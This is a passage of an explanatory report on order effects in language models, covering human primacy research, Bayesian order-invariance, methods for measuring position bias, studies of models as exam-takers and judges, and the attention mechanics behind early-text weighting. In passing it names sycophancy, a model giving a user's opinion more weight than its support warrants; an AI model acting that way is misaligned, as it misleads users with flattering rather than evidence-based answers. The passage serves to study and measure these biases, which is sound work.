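# Primacy effects in the views and claims that language models adopt

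## What a primacy effect is, and when order should matter

A language model reads text and produces a continuation of it, such as the answer to a question. When the text contains conflicting claims, the answer can depend on which claim came first. An order effect is a change in a model's answer caused only by rearranging the same material. A primacy effect is an order effect that favours earlier material, and a recency effect is one that favours later material.

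Suppose a doctor asks a model whether a drug lowers blood pressure and pastes in two trial reports. The trials were equally large and careful, but their results conflict, so the reports favour neither answer. If the model answers yes when the favourable report comes first and no when the unfavourable one does, the order of the reports alone determines its answer.

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, ran a similar test on 920 yes/no health questions. Each question came with two web pages, one that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. In the pair on vaping, for example, one page warns of a serious lung condition and the other calls vaping harmless. Six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) answered every question with the pages in both orders. Average accuracy was 0.825 with the correct page first and 0.714 with it second,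 and reversing the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models showed a primacy effect, doing better with the correct page first, but its size varied. Phi-4 dropped from 0.847 to 0.653 when the correct page came second, while Qwen3.5-9B dropped only from 0.836 to 0.815. The two pages were not equally strong, since one was right and the models already knew some medicine. With no pages at all, average accuracy was 0.824, so adding the pair made almost no difference on average when the correct page came first and lowered accuracy by 0.11 when the incorrect page did.

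Other material produces a recency effect, in which what comes later has more influence. In *Same evidence, different judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models that accept images or speech a text and a picture or recording that contradicted it. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the order of the two sources. The picture or recording influenced the answer more when it came after the text.

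### Context, turns and what it means to adopt a claim

The context is all the text a model can read when it produces its next words. In a chat service, it usually opens with a system prompt, instructions that the company running the service writes and the user normally does not see. The messages from the user and the model, called turns, come next, along with any documents that the user or a search tool has added. The model keeps no separate record of the conversation, so the software supplies the earlier text again at each turn.

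Most current chat models process text from left to right, so when they process a word, they can use the words before it but not those after it. If report A comes before report B, the model can use A while processing B, but not the reverse. Its answer comes after both reports and can draw on both. This asymmetry makes order effects possible, but it doesn't determine whether they favor the earlier or the later report.

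In this report, "adopts" describes a model's output, whether or not the model has convictions. A model's stated belief is the answer it gives when asked, or the probability of that answer. There are two common ways to obtain the probability. Han and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, had most of their models write a probability as a number. They point out that belief in the ordinary sense is richer than one number.

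A stance is the side a model takes on a contested question. Loyalty is its tendency to favour one party when parties conflict, and only behaviour can reveal it. For example, an assistant negotiating for a buyer shows its loyalty by how it responds when the seller asks for the buyer's highest price. A persona is the character, role or manner a model displays in a conversation.

### Order effects in people

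In the classic experiment, reported in *Forming impressions of personality* (1946), the psychologist Solomon Asch read a list of traits to 34 people: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the same list backwards. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described a person whose difficulties got in the way of real abilities. A third group of 24 heard both versions, one after the other, and 14 of them said their impression had changed.

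Asch argued that this effect arose because the early traits set a "direction" and listeners fitted the later traits to it, so that "impulsive" sounded like a merit after "intelligent" and like a fault after "envious". He distinguished this from an effect of position alone, such as people's known tendency to recall the first items of a list better than the middle ones. Similarly, an early document might count for more with a model just because of its position, or it might change how the model interprets the documents that follow.

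The effect in people is probably modest. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in a record of replication attempts, lists a 2018 replication by Sullivan that found a small primacy effect. In models, the same task has given mixed results. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) built 200 pairs of job candidates from Asch's vocabulary. The two candidates in a pair had identical traits, but one description began with the good traits and the other with the bad. When asked to choose between them, GPT-4o chose the candidate with the good traits first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. Gemini 1.5 Flash split evenly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to choose. When the models rated each candidate separately from 1 to 5, GPT-4o and Claude mostly gave equal ratings, but where ratings differed, all three models tended to rate the candidate whose bad traits came first higher. Gemini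 rated that candidate higher in 59% of pairs and the other higher in 1.5%. This is a recency effect, and it appeared in the version closer to Asch's own, since Asch read each order to a separate group and never asked anyone to choose between candidates.

For people, the best-known account of why the direction of an order effect depends on the task is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. It treats belief as a number between 0 and 1 that each new item of evidence raises or lowers. An item changes the belief more when the belief is further from the end of the scale it is moving towards, so evidence against a claim lowers a high belief more than a low one.

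If a person starts with a belief of 0.5 and moves halfway toward 1 after favourable evidence and halfway toward 0 after unfavourable evidence, the order affects the result. With the favourable evidence first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. In the opposite order, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The person ends up nearer to whatever came last, so judging after every item produces recency when the evidence is mixed. In the model, a person who judges only once, at the end, uses the early material as a starting point and adjusts for the rest in a single step, which tends to produce primacy for short and simple series. If the items are complex, people judge step by step instead, which produces recency again.

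*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when the evidence was inconsistent, and more of it when the items lay further apart in value. Training the participants did not remove it. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (Allahverdyan and Galstyan, 2014) reviews the human experiments and reports that recency is usual when people judge soon after the last item, but that primacy takes over after a long enough wait. Some apparent primacy, according to the review, is due to fading attention, because people attend less to the second message than to the first. One experiment that balanced attention found recency instead, although another that took precautions against fading attention still found primacy. Saying only that people or models show primacy leaves out most of what determines the result.

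### Why order should not matter

The case for order-invariance, which means giving the same answer to the same material in every order, rests on Bayes' rule. The rule describes how evidence should change the odds of a claim, that is, the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each report has a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If the reports are independent once the true answer is given, their ratios multiply:

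odds after both reports = prior odds × ratio of report 1 × ratio of report 2

Multiplication gives the same product in any order. If the doctor starts undecided, with odds of 1, and the favourable report has a ratio of 3 and the unfavourable one a ratio of 1/3, the final odds are 1 × 3 × 1/3 = 1, a probability of 0.5, whichever report comes first.

Logarithms make departures from this easier to see, because they turn the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is measured in nats. The favourable report adds 1.099 nats and the unfavourable one subtracts 1.099. Suppose a model gives the report it reads first 1.5 times its proper weight. With the favourable report first, the total is 1.648 − 1.099 = 0.549 nats, a probability of 0.634. With the unfavourable report first, the probability is 0.366. The two answers fall on opposite sides of 0.5, even though the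 model read the same two reports in both cases.

*The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* (Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues, 2022) uses a formula that shows which errors produce order effects. After each new item, the log-odds equal the previous log-odds times one weight, plus the new item's log-ratio times another. The second weight scales every item alike, so a reader who gives all evidence half its proper weight is too cautious but reaches the same belief in either order. Order matters when the weight on the previous log-odds differs from 1. A weight above 1 gives primacy, and a weight below 1 gives recency. A weight of 1.5 reproduces the example exactly. The table shows the probability of "yes" for the two drug reports, and its example of recency uses a weight of 0.88, taken from the paper's simulations.

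| Order of the reports | Weight on previous belief: 1 | Weight: 1.5 | Weight: 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, then unfavourable | 0.500 | 0.634 | 0.467 |
| Unfavourable, then favourable | 0.500 | 0.366 | 0.533 |

Small departures from 1 compound over a long series. With a weight of 0.88, the first of eight items ends up counting about 41% as much as the last. Ashinoff and colleagues showed people eight beads drawn one at a time from a hidden box and had them estimate, after each bead, which of two boxes it came from. They found a recency effect, as a weight below 1 predicts.

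Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, showed people four signals in varying orders and found order effects in only a quarter to a third of participants. That minority overreacted when the last signal contradicted the others, giving probabilities 25 to 57 percentage points lower than when the same contradiction came earlier. Most participants gave much the same answer in every order, so ordinary people can meet the standard of order-invariance, at least with simple evidence.

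The argument also holds when the reports are not independent. Suppose that both trial reports draw on the same patients. Whichever report is read second then adds less than it would alone. But the probability of seeing both reports, given the claim, is the same in either order, so the final odds are too. Independence simplifies the arithmetic, but the argument requires only that the fact in question stays fixed and that the order of the reports carries no information of its own.

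Language models often fall short of this standard. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared them with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a curve from a few measured points. Unlike the language models, the Gaussian process reached the same final state whatever the order of the points. Igoe and colleagues measured this order dependence in models that judged biological hypotheses from published experimental results. Of the three versions they trained, the one with the most accurate probabilities overall also had the largest primacy bias, about 0.23 nats, compared with 1.099 nats for the favourable drug report.

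People may have a good reason to weight evidence unevenly. Ashinoff and colleagues found some support for the idea that people discount their earlier beliefs because they remember them imprecisely. This reason applies less to a model that has both reports in its context when it answers, though a model may also have trouble with a very long context.

### When order should matter

In real text, order often carries information, most clearly when a later statement corrects an earlier one. If a hospital notice gives a dose of 50 mg and a later notice, marked as a correction, gives 5 mg, the reader should use 5 mg. The label or the date justifies this choice, and would still justify it if the notices were printed in reverse order, so this is not a recency effect.

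*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested a similar case, giving models conflicting sources, one more recent than the other. Gemma and Qwen3 models followed the more recent source quite reliably, but accuracy was generally higher when that source also came later in the prompt. Because the timing already determined which source to use, the remaining difference was a true order effect. It was small in Gemma models and larger in some Qwen3 models.

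Without dates, a reader may reasonably take order as a clue to time. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, give the example of an allergy drug that makes people drowsy at first but stops doing so after some days. When effects change over time, recent experience is the better guide to what happens next. The right weighting depends on the question. The latest days should count more when predicting whether the drug will cause drowsiness tomorrow, but not when estimating its average effect over the month.

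Order is harder to test with replies, because a reply depends on what it answers. "That trial had only nine patients" is an objection when it follows a claim about the trial but nearly meaningless when it comes first, so swapping the two changes the content as well as the position. In a debate, the second speaker can also answer the first, and may win by having the better-informed argument. A fair test of order therefore needs statements that stand on their own. Asch's traits come close, although listeners interpret each one in light of those around it. Both orders contained the same six traits, so a listener who waited for the full list had no reason to judge the two orders differently. Some of those who reported no change said they had waited.

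In a ranked list, position is itself evidence. Suppose a search engine ranks the two drug reports, which otherwise cancel out, and puts the one with the right answer first 63.4% of the time. The doctor should then give a probability of 0.634 to the top report's conclusion. That same probability was an error when the order was arbitrary. A model that favors early text may be applying a habit that suits ranked lists to unranked material. Some psychologists have similarly proposed that people favor early information because they assume speakers mention the most important things first, but Sullivan's replication found no evidence for this.

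The role of order is hardest to judge with instructions. The system prompt comes first, and models often follow it when a user later asks for something that conflicts with it. If they do so because it comes from the company responsible for the service, they are responding to its source rather than its position. To show a primacy effect, a researcher would need to test two conflicting instructions with the same authority in both orders. Even then, it might be right for the model to follow the later one, since people who give a second instruction have often changed their minds.

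### Effects that resemble primacy

Several other tendencies can look like primacy in an experiment that uses only one order. Anchoring is the pull of a starting value on a later estimate, and it can occur even when the value is irrelevant and there is no competing evidence to reorder. Sycophancy is giving a user's opinion more weight than its support warrants, wherever in the conversation the opinion appears. A commitment effect is a model's tendency to keep an answer because the context shows that the model already gave it. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a similar effect in mock jurors, whose tentative verdicts affected their final ones. Persistence means that a stance or persona continues after the text that set it up has passed or been removed. It shows primacy only if the same text would have had less influence when placed later.

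## How order effects are measured, starting with answer options

To measure an order effect, a researcher has to move one piece of text and keep everything else the same. This is easiest with a list of answer options. An option such as "50 mg" is short and doesn't depend on the options around it, so it means the same thing wherever it appears. Models also choose from lists in ordinary use, such as when they take multiple-choice exams, compare job applicants or judge which of two other models gave the better answer.

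### The swap test and counterbalancing

In a swap test, the researcher asks the same question twice, with the two options in opposite orders. Suppose a model has to pick the better of two summaries, X and Y. If it picks X both times, or Y both times, order does not determine its choice. If it picks whichever summary comes first, it shows a primacy effect on that item, and if it picks whichever comes second, it shows a recency effect. The researcher needs both orders because a model that picks X when X comes first might also pick X when it comes second.

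Counterbalancing means running every item in each order, so that no option benefits from its position more than another. With two options, this takes two prompts per item. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four of them are enough to put each option in each position once: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) applied the same principle to judges that pick a score from a list of described scores, using orders in which every score appears twice in each position. Rotating a list balances positions but not neighbours. In the four orders above, B comes directly after A three times but never directly before it. Rotation therefore doesn't remove any advantage an option may get from coming right after a weak one.

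Shi, Ma and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges*, ran more than 150,000 evaluations with 15 judge models and measured three properties: whether a judge repeats its verdict when nothing changes, whether it keeps its verdict when the order changes, and whether the verdicts that change favour one position. A judge can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### The size of an effect in nats

If the model gives a probability, the researcher can also measure how strongly order matters, even when the final answer stays the same. A simple estimator takes half the difference between a claim's log-odds in its first and last placements:

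order effect = ½ × (log-odds when the claim comes first − log-odds when it comes last)

In the example of the two drug reports, the probability of "yes" was 0.634 with the favourable report first and 0.366 with it last. The log-odds are ln(0.634/0.366) = 0.549 and ln(0.366/0.634) = −0.549. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1.099 nats, half of which is 0.549. This result is positive, which means primacy; a negative result would mean recency.

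The estimator takes half the difference because a swap gives the first position to one report and takes it away from the other, so the full difference counts the advantage of coming first twice. In the example, the extra weight on the first report was 0.549 nats, and the estimator returns that value.

Log-odds also separate the effect of position from the effect of content. If the content of two options favours one of them by *c* nats and the first position adds *p* nats, that option has log-odds of *c* + *p* when it comes first and *c* − *p* when it comes last. Half the difference between these values is *p*, and half their sum is *c*. Percentages don't separate the two effects as cleanly. Suppose that moving a claim from last to first raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.6, and that the same move raises a better supported claim from 0.8 to 0.9. The increases are 20 and 10 percentage points,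 but *p* is 0.405 nats in both cases. The second increase is smaller because the probability is already close to 1.

Subtracting one log-odds from the other also removes any constant tendency to answer "yes" whatever the evidence, because that tendency adds the same amount to both. This method assumes that position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of an item. The amount can differ between items, so the researcher should calculate it for each item before averaging.

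Many studies record only which option the model picked, then report how often it picked the first option or how often swapping the options changed its choice (the flip rate). Log-odds would be awkward for these data because an option picked every time has infinite log-odds. With three or more options, comparing the first with the last also misses any preference for the middle.

### An average of zero can hide large effects

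Suppose order shifts one item by 1.5 nats towards the first option and another by 1.5 nats towards the second. The average shift is zero, although order may have decided both answers. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) points out that a model with no overall preference for a position may still be sensitive to order, although a model that ignores order has no such preference.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) turns this into an equation. When each option appears equally often in each position, an item whose answer never changes adds equally to every position's count. Any unevenness in the counts must therefore come from the items that flip:

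spread of choices over positions = flip rate × skew of the flipping items

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the shares that the positions receive, and the skew is the same quantity for only the items that flip. A model that picks the first of two options 60% of the time might flip on 20% of items, always towards the first. It might instead flip on every item, towards the first on 60% of them and towards the second on 40%. The overall rate is the same in both cases, even though in the second every answer changes when the options are swapped.

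Real models show this kind of cancellation. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6.1-sol 1,700 exam questions, then asked them again with the options reversed. After the reversal, 56 correct answers became wrong, 62 wrong answers became correct, and 52 wrong answers changed to a different wrong answer. One answer in ten changed, but accuracy rose by only six questions, about a third of a percentage point.

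### Why repeated runs are not independent

Some of those changes might have happened without any reordering. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, so an identical prompt should produce an identical answer. In practice, the answers from models that run on a company's servers still vary a little.

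Repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent observations, and counting them as if they were can make chance look like an order effect. Suppose a model judges 20 pairs of summaries and order decides its choice on all of them, in favour of the first position on 13 pairs and the second on 7. The 65% for the first position is 1.3 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance. If the researcher runs each pair 50 times at temperature zero and treats the results as 1,000 observations, the same 65% appears to be 9.5 standard errors above 50%, even though the model has still judged only 20 pairs. The two orders of a pair are not independent either, since they share content. Song and colleagues accounted for this dependence by keeping all orders and repeats of a question together when they calculated their margins of error.

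At a higher temperature, repeated runs are random draws, so they show how strongly the model leans when given one pair, but not how it leans when given other pairs.

Repeating a question without reordering its options provides a control. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) gave models each question in six orders, and also gave two Gemini models one order six times at temperature zero. Subtracting the flip rate for the repeats from the flip rate for the reorderings gives an estimate of the effect of order, which they found to be substantial. Across 18 models, the share of items whose answer changed at least once under reordering ranged from 9% for ChatGPT 5.5 to 79% for the smallest Qwen model, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 13%. These figures are before subtraction, and they count any change across six orders, so they would be lower in a test with only two.

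Song and colleagues ran the control on every model, sending each question in eight orders and also as eight identical requests. They mainly studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list, and twelve imitations of it. The imitations gave the same answer to all eight identical requests on at least 91.9% of questions. But of the questions they first answered correctly, they answered between 23.2% and 64.2% incorrectly in at least one other order. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that judges can also be consistent across repeated runs yet sensitive to order. Of the 21 judges they tested, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias, yet its verdicts agreed almost perfectly across repeated runs (0.992, where 1 is perfect), which is possible because a judge that always picks the first answer gives the same verdict every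 time.

### Separating an option's position from its label

In *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, an early study of chat models, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 strongly favoured options near the top of a list. They gave the model a text and a numbered list of categories and asked which category fitted. They shuffled the list twice for each text and compared the two answers. On TACRED, a dataset with 42 categories for the relation between two things in a sentence, the answer changed for 87.9% of texts. On Banking77, a set of requests to a bank such as "I need a new PIN", it changed for 35.7%. Among the answers that changed, the model favoured categories near the top, and more so on the harder tasks. Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference.

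The category at the top of the list was also "Label 1", so this result may reflect a preference for low numbers rather than early text. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Zheng and colleagues later identified the letters A, B, C and D as one main cause of models' preference for certain options.

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, separated the effect of an option's position from the effect of its label. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three sets of five countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They varied the order of the last two sets and, independently, the order of their labels, so that C sometimes came before B. They also varied whether the labels were letters or symbols, whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set, and whether GPT-4 had to explain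 its choice. These five factors, with two versions each, gave 32 prompts for each triplet of sets, or 5,760 prompts across 180 triplets.

GPT-4 chose the first of the two sets 63.21% of the time and preferred B to C 74.27% of the time. An unbiased model would do each 50% of the time, so position and label each had a separate effect. For scale, a claim with a probability of 0.632 when it comes first and 0.368 when it comes last would show an effect of 0.541 nats, nearly the same as in the drug example.

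The two effects also interacted, and position mattered more without familiar labels. GPT-4 chose the first set 53.55% of the time when the labels were letters, but 73.35% of the time when they were symbols such as % and *. Asking for an explanation lowered the rate of choosing the first set from 67.87% to 58.28%. When the labels ran A, B, C and the question asked for the closer set, both tendencies favored B, and GPT-4 chose it 91.67% of the time. That prompt is a natural one to use, but a researcher who used only that prompt would have learned little about the sets.

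A second experiment by Brucks and Toubia helps to show whether GPT-4 favours early options because it treats any list as ranked. In some prompts, they told it that they had randomised the order and labels. It still chose the first option 63.82% of the time, against 65.00% when they told it that they had chosen the order. If the preference was an inference about how people write lists, GPT-4 did not revise it on being told that the order was random. Llama 3.1 didn't respond sensibly to the information either, since either statement reversed the effect and made it favour the second option.

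### Option quality and the middle of three

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that the direction of the effect depends on how good the options are. Three small models played a hiring manager and picked the stronger of two résumés for a job as a mechanical engineer, nurse, journalist or estate agent. The models also picked the better of two paint colours for a child's room, a choice that involves no names, genders or careers. Both tasks had four tiers of quality, with colours such as aqua and sky blue in the best tier and black and charcoal in the worst. Within each tier, the researchers selected pairs in which neither option consistently won and ran every pair in both orders.

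The table shows the percentage of choices that went to the first option at temperature 1. Without an order effect, every figure would be near 50.

| Task and model | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Résumés, Claude 3 Haiku | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Résumés, Llama 3 8B | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |
| Colours, GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
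| Colours, Claude 3 Haiku | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Colours, Llama 3 8B | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Colours, Claude 4 Sonnet | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

All the models favoured the first option in the top tier and the second in the bottom tier, but they switched at different points. Claude 3 Haiku switched after the top tier in both tasks, while Llama 3 8B still leaned towards the first of two mediocre colours, though not significantly. Claude 4 Sonnet, a much larger model that the researchers added as a check, followed the same pattern.

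The pattern has been tested on only a few pairs of options. Each colour figure comes from 100 runs of a single pair, and each résumé figure comes from four pairs of résumés, one per profession, under various names. The very small p-values in the paper, some below 10⁻²⁵, therefore establish the effect for these pairs, not for good and bad options in general. However, the same shift appeared in two unrelated tasks and in every model, which supports the general claim.

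Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with a standard absorbed from its training data, overrating options above the standard, which favours the first, and underrating those below it. They acknowledge that this does not explain the results with three options. GPT-4o-mini again favoured the first of three top résumés, but in the lower three tiers it chose the middle one 82% to 92% of the time. At temperature zero, it always picked the middle one of three plain colours. With its second tier of colours, Llama 3 8B never picked the middle one and split its choices evenly between first and last, so comparing only those two positions would have shown no order effect.

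The résumé comparisons also showed that a fair test has to counterbalance candidates' names as well as their positions. Claude 3 Haiku picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although each name appeared equally often on each résumé. All three models leaned towards female candidates, but position had a stronger effect than gender. When a man and a woman competed, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time.

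### Tie-breaking or a distorted preference

When a model has no preference between two colours but must name one, naming whichever is listed first does little harm. Yin and colleagues call this tie-breaking. They call it a distortion when the model names the first colour but would otherwise prefer the second, which is worse. At temperature zero the two cases look identical, because the model picks the first-listed colour in both orders.

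Their test uses a higher temperature to tell the cases apart, and they illustrate it with invented numbers. Suppose a model assigns a value of 5 to option *a* and 5.1 to option *b*, and coming first adds 0.2. Without randomness, the first option always wins, since 5.2 beats 5.1 and 5.3 beats 5. Now add a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value. Option *b* wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% across both orders. If the options had equal value, each would win half the time across both orders. So the model prefers *b*, but the effect of position hides this preference at temperature zero.

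The log-odds estimator gives the same diagnosis and also measures the size of each effect. From 87.5% and 37.5%, it puts the effect of position at 1.23 nats and the preference for *b* at 0.72 nats. Order reverses the choice because the position effect is larger than the preference. If the preference were larger, the model would choose *b* in both orders, which Yin and colleagues call a robust preference. If the preference were zero, order would only break a tie. They call a preference fragile when it is above zero but smaller than the position effect, as it is here.

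In the colour task at temperature zero, all twelve combinations of model and tier followed position at least 98% of the time. The researchers then ran each pair 600 times at temperature 1. In eight of the twelve colour tests and five of the twelve résumé tests, the model chose one option significantly more often across both orders. The widest margin was 66% to 34%, when Llama 3 8B compared two mediocre résumés.

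Most of the margins were small, such as 56% to 44%, as expected for pairs that the researchers had selected for being close. No colour is correct for a child's room, so a "distorted" choice here is only one that conflicts with the model's own average choice. The harm is easier to see when a question has a correct answer. The 56 correct answers that GPT-6.1-sol lost when the options were reversed were not all ties between equally good options, though a model that is guessing may treat them as ties.

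### Recent models on exams and as judges

On questions with known answers, position matters less in larger models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in about 14,000 exam questions. When the models answered directly, accuracy differed by up to 15.3 percentage points between positions for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. Adding five worked questions to the prompt widened the small model's gap to 56.9 points. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap in most models, and models that reason at length before answering had almost no gap. The gaps were often larger in other languages. GPT-5.2 had a 20.8-point gap in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning.

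These gaps are differences in accuracy, so they don't show gains and losses that cancel out. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answer options of a law school admission test made no significant difference to any model's accuracy, but small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers, and frontier models changed up to 6.2%. The paper attributes the small models' changes to randomness, because gains and losses were about equal. But they could also be equal if the order helped on some questions and hurt on others. Distinguishing the two explanations would require testing the models repeatedly with the same order.

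Easy tests can hide order effects. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested models on questions from five subjects with the answer options in every possible order, making 24,000 requests in all. Tamba could detect position bias only when a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, models give too few wrong answers for a pattern to show. Tamba concludes that finding no effect in a frontier model on such a test means the bias could not be measured, not that the model is unbiased.

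Judging is a harder case because the options are often close in quality. LechMazur (2026) built a benchmark in which models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders, after noticing that GPT-5.4 kept favouring the first item in everyday comparisons. Among pairs on which a model gave a clear verdict both times, the median model chose a different story after the order was swapped in 45% of cases. GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, did so in 66%, the most of any model. On average, models picked the first story 63% of the time and rated it 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale, though Mistral Large 3 tended to favour the second.

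A model with these typical figures would follow the first position on about 35.5% of pairs and the second on 9.5%, so primacy would be more common than recency, but not universal. Models could also decline to decide, which makes low flip rates harder to interpret. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, at 20%, but decided only 55% of pairs.

The effect was weaker when Norman and colleagues tested judges on answers that differed more. The first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. These figures ignore direction, so GPT-5.4 may have chosen the first answer in either 58.3% or 41.7% of comparisons. Among the 16 judges that also took a consistency test, the median judge flipped on about 9% of pairs in an easier benchmark and 17% in a harder one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1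 Pro flipped less on the harder one.

Norman and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning where they could, yet order still affected GPT-5.4 far less than it did with the stories, where the model could reason at length. The stories were nearly identical, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, the finding that reasoning makes models nearly immune to order effects is also limited, because it comes from questions with one right answer, which a model can find by reasoning. There may be no right answer to find when two stories are nearly identical.

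Judges remain unstable on subjective questions. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared chatbot answers that contained advertising. Swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.36% of the time for the most consistent judge. The average was 33.87% when the advertising was unlabeled and 28.93% when it was labeled.

The position a judge model favors can also change with the material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries of texts. Among the pairs where its choice followed position, it picked the second summary in 273 and the first in 27. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corresponding counts were 794 and one. GPT-4o-mini's preferred position also changed with quality in the résumé task. A label such as "primacy-biased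 judge" therefore describes a model on one kind of material, and a correction that works there could worsen the bias on another.

### From choosing an option to adopting a claim

Because a list forces a choice, a model with no view can just name the first option. Choosing that option is therefore different from believing the first claim or siding with the first speaker. In the test with Asch's traits, GPT-4o showed an order effect when it chose between candidates, but mostly not when it rated them separately.

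Answer options and evidence also have separate orders. The doctor's prompt might contain two trial reports and end with "Does the drug work, yes or no?" A model could favour the first report, the first answer word or both. Testing this takes four prompts, which combine each order of the reports with each order of "yes" and "no". A constant preference for an answer word drops out of the log-odds estimate for the reports, but a preference that grows when the reports conflict does not, and only the four-way test would detect that.

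Documents and conversations can differ in length, wording and source, while short answer options mostly avoid these differences. A long report may seem to offer more evidence, and it also pushes whatever comes before it further from the end of the prompt. The researcher can match the lengths or give each claim a long and a short version. The wording should also be matched or varied in this way, because "the trial proves" may persuade a model more than "the trial suggests". If a health agency always makes the first claim and a blog the second, trust in the agency will look like primacy, so each source should support each claim equally often, just as each name appeared equally often on each résumé.

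Effects of order are easy to confuse with effects of distance from the question. When the question follows two documents, the second document is both later and closer to the question, so an apparent recency effect may be a preference for nearby text. Placing the question before the documents, or adding neutral text between the last document and the question, changes the distance without changing their order.

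In a conversation, the speaker also matters. The first claim may come from the user, from another person whom the user quotes, or from the model's own earlier turn. A model that keeps the user's claim may be sycophantic, and one that keeps its own may show a commitment effect. To isolate the effect of order, researchers have to present each claim under each speaker in each position, in statements that do not reply to one another. Combining two orders with two versions each of length, wording, source, distance and speaker would take 64 prompts per item, twice as many as Brucks and Toubia used. Holding some of these factors fixed reduces the number of prompts, but the result then applies only to the versions tested.

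## Why early text can carry more weight inside a model

Nearly all chat models are transformers, neural networks that rely on an operation called attention. One feature of this design gives early text more influence on the answer, even before training. Other features favour recent text, and training can strengthen either tendency.

### Attention and the causal mask

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then revises these lists in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens. In "the drug worked because it relaxed the arteries", the token "it" may take most of its information from "drug", so its list comes to represent the drug. The model calculates the weights, which are positive and sum to 1, from scores for how relevant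 one token is to another.

Chat models process text left to right because of the causal mask, which sets each token's attention weights on later tokens to zero, so the first token can use information only from itself. Without the mask, a model learning to predict each token from the ones before it would have access to the token it was supposed to predict. The model predicts the next token from the list of numbers at the last position, so early text affects the prediction only through what reaches that position.

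### A toy case with four tokens

Suppose a text has four tokens, and each divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. The second token gives half its attention to the first and half to itself, the third divides its attention into thirds, and the fourth into quarters. After one layer, each token contributes 0.25 to the last position, so order makes no difference there.

In the second layer, the last position again averages all four positions equally, but all except the first now contain mixtures of tokens. Token 1 makes up all of the first position, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share of the last position is now ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.52. Token 4 appears only in the fourth position, where it makes up a quarter, so its share is ¼ × ¼ = 0.06. Tokens 2 and 3 contribute 0.27 and 0.15.

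Early tokens carry more weight, regardless of their content, because they reach the last position by more routes. If the first two tokens were the favourable drug report and the other two were the unfavourable one, the first report would make up 0.79 of the final mixture.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the shares for any number of tokens and layers. In a long text, the influence of a token that is a fraction *x* of the way through, after *H* layers, is proportional to:

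(ln 1/*x*)^(*H*−1) / (*H*−1)!

With one layer, every part of the text contributes equally to the final mixture, so the first tenth supplies 10% of it. That share rises to 33% after two layers and 60% after three.

### Why nearby text can win instead

Two other parts of a transformer counteract this by favouring recent text. Positional encodings mark each token's position, and common types give nearby tokens more weight. A decay mask lowers the relevance score by a fixed amount, *m*, for every token of distance. Rotary encoding, a popular alternative, rotates the lists by an angle that depends on position, which usually produces a much gentler decline. Residual connections add each layer's result to a token's existing list instead of replacing it, so the last position keeps much of its own content.

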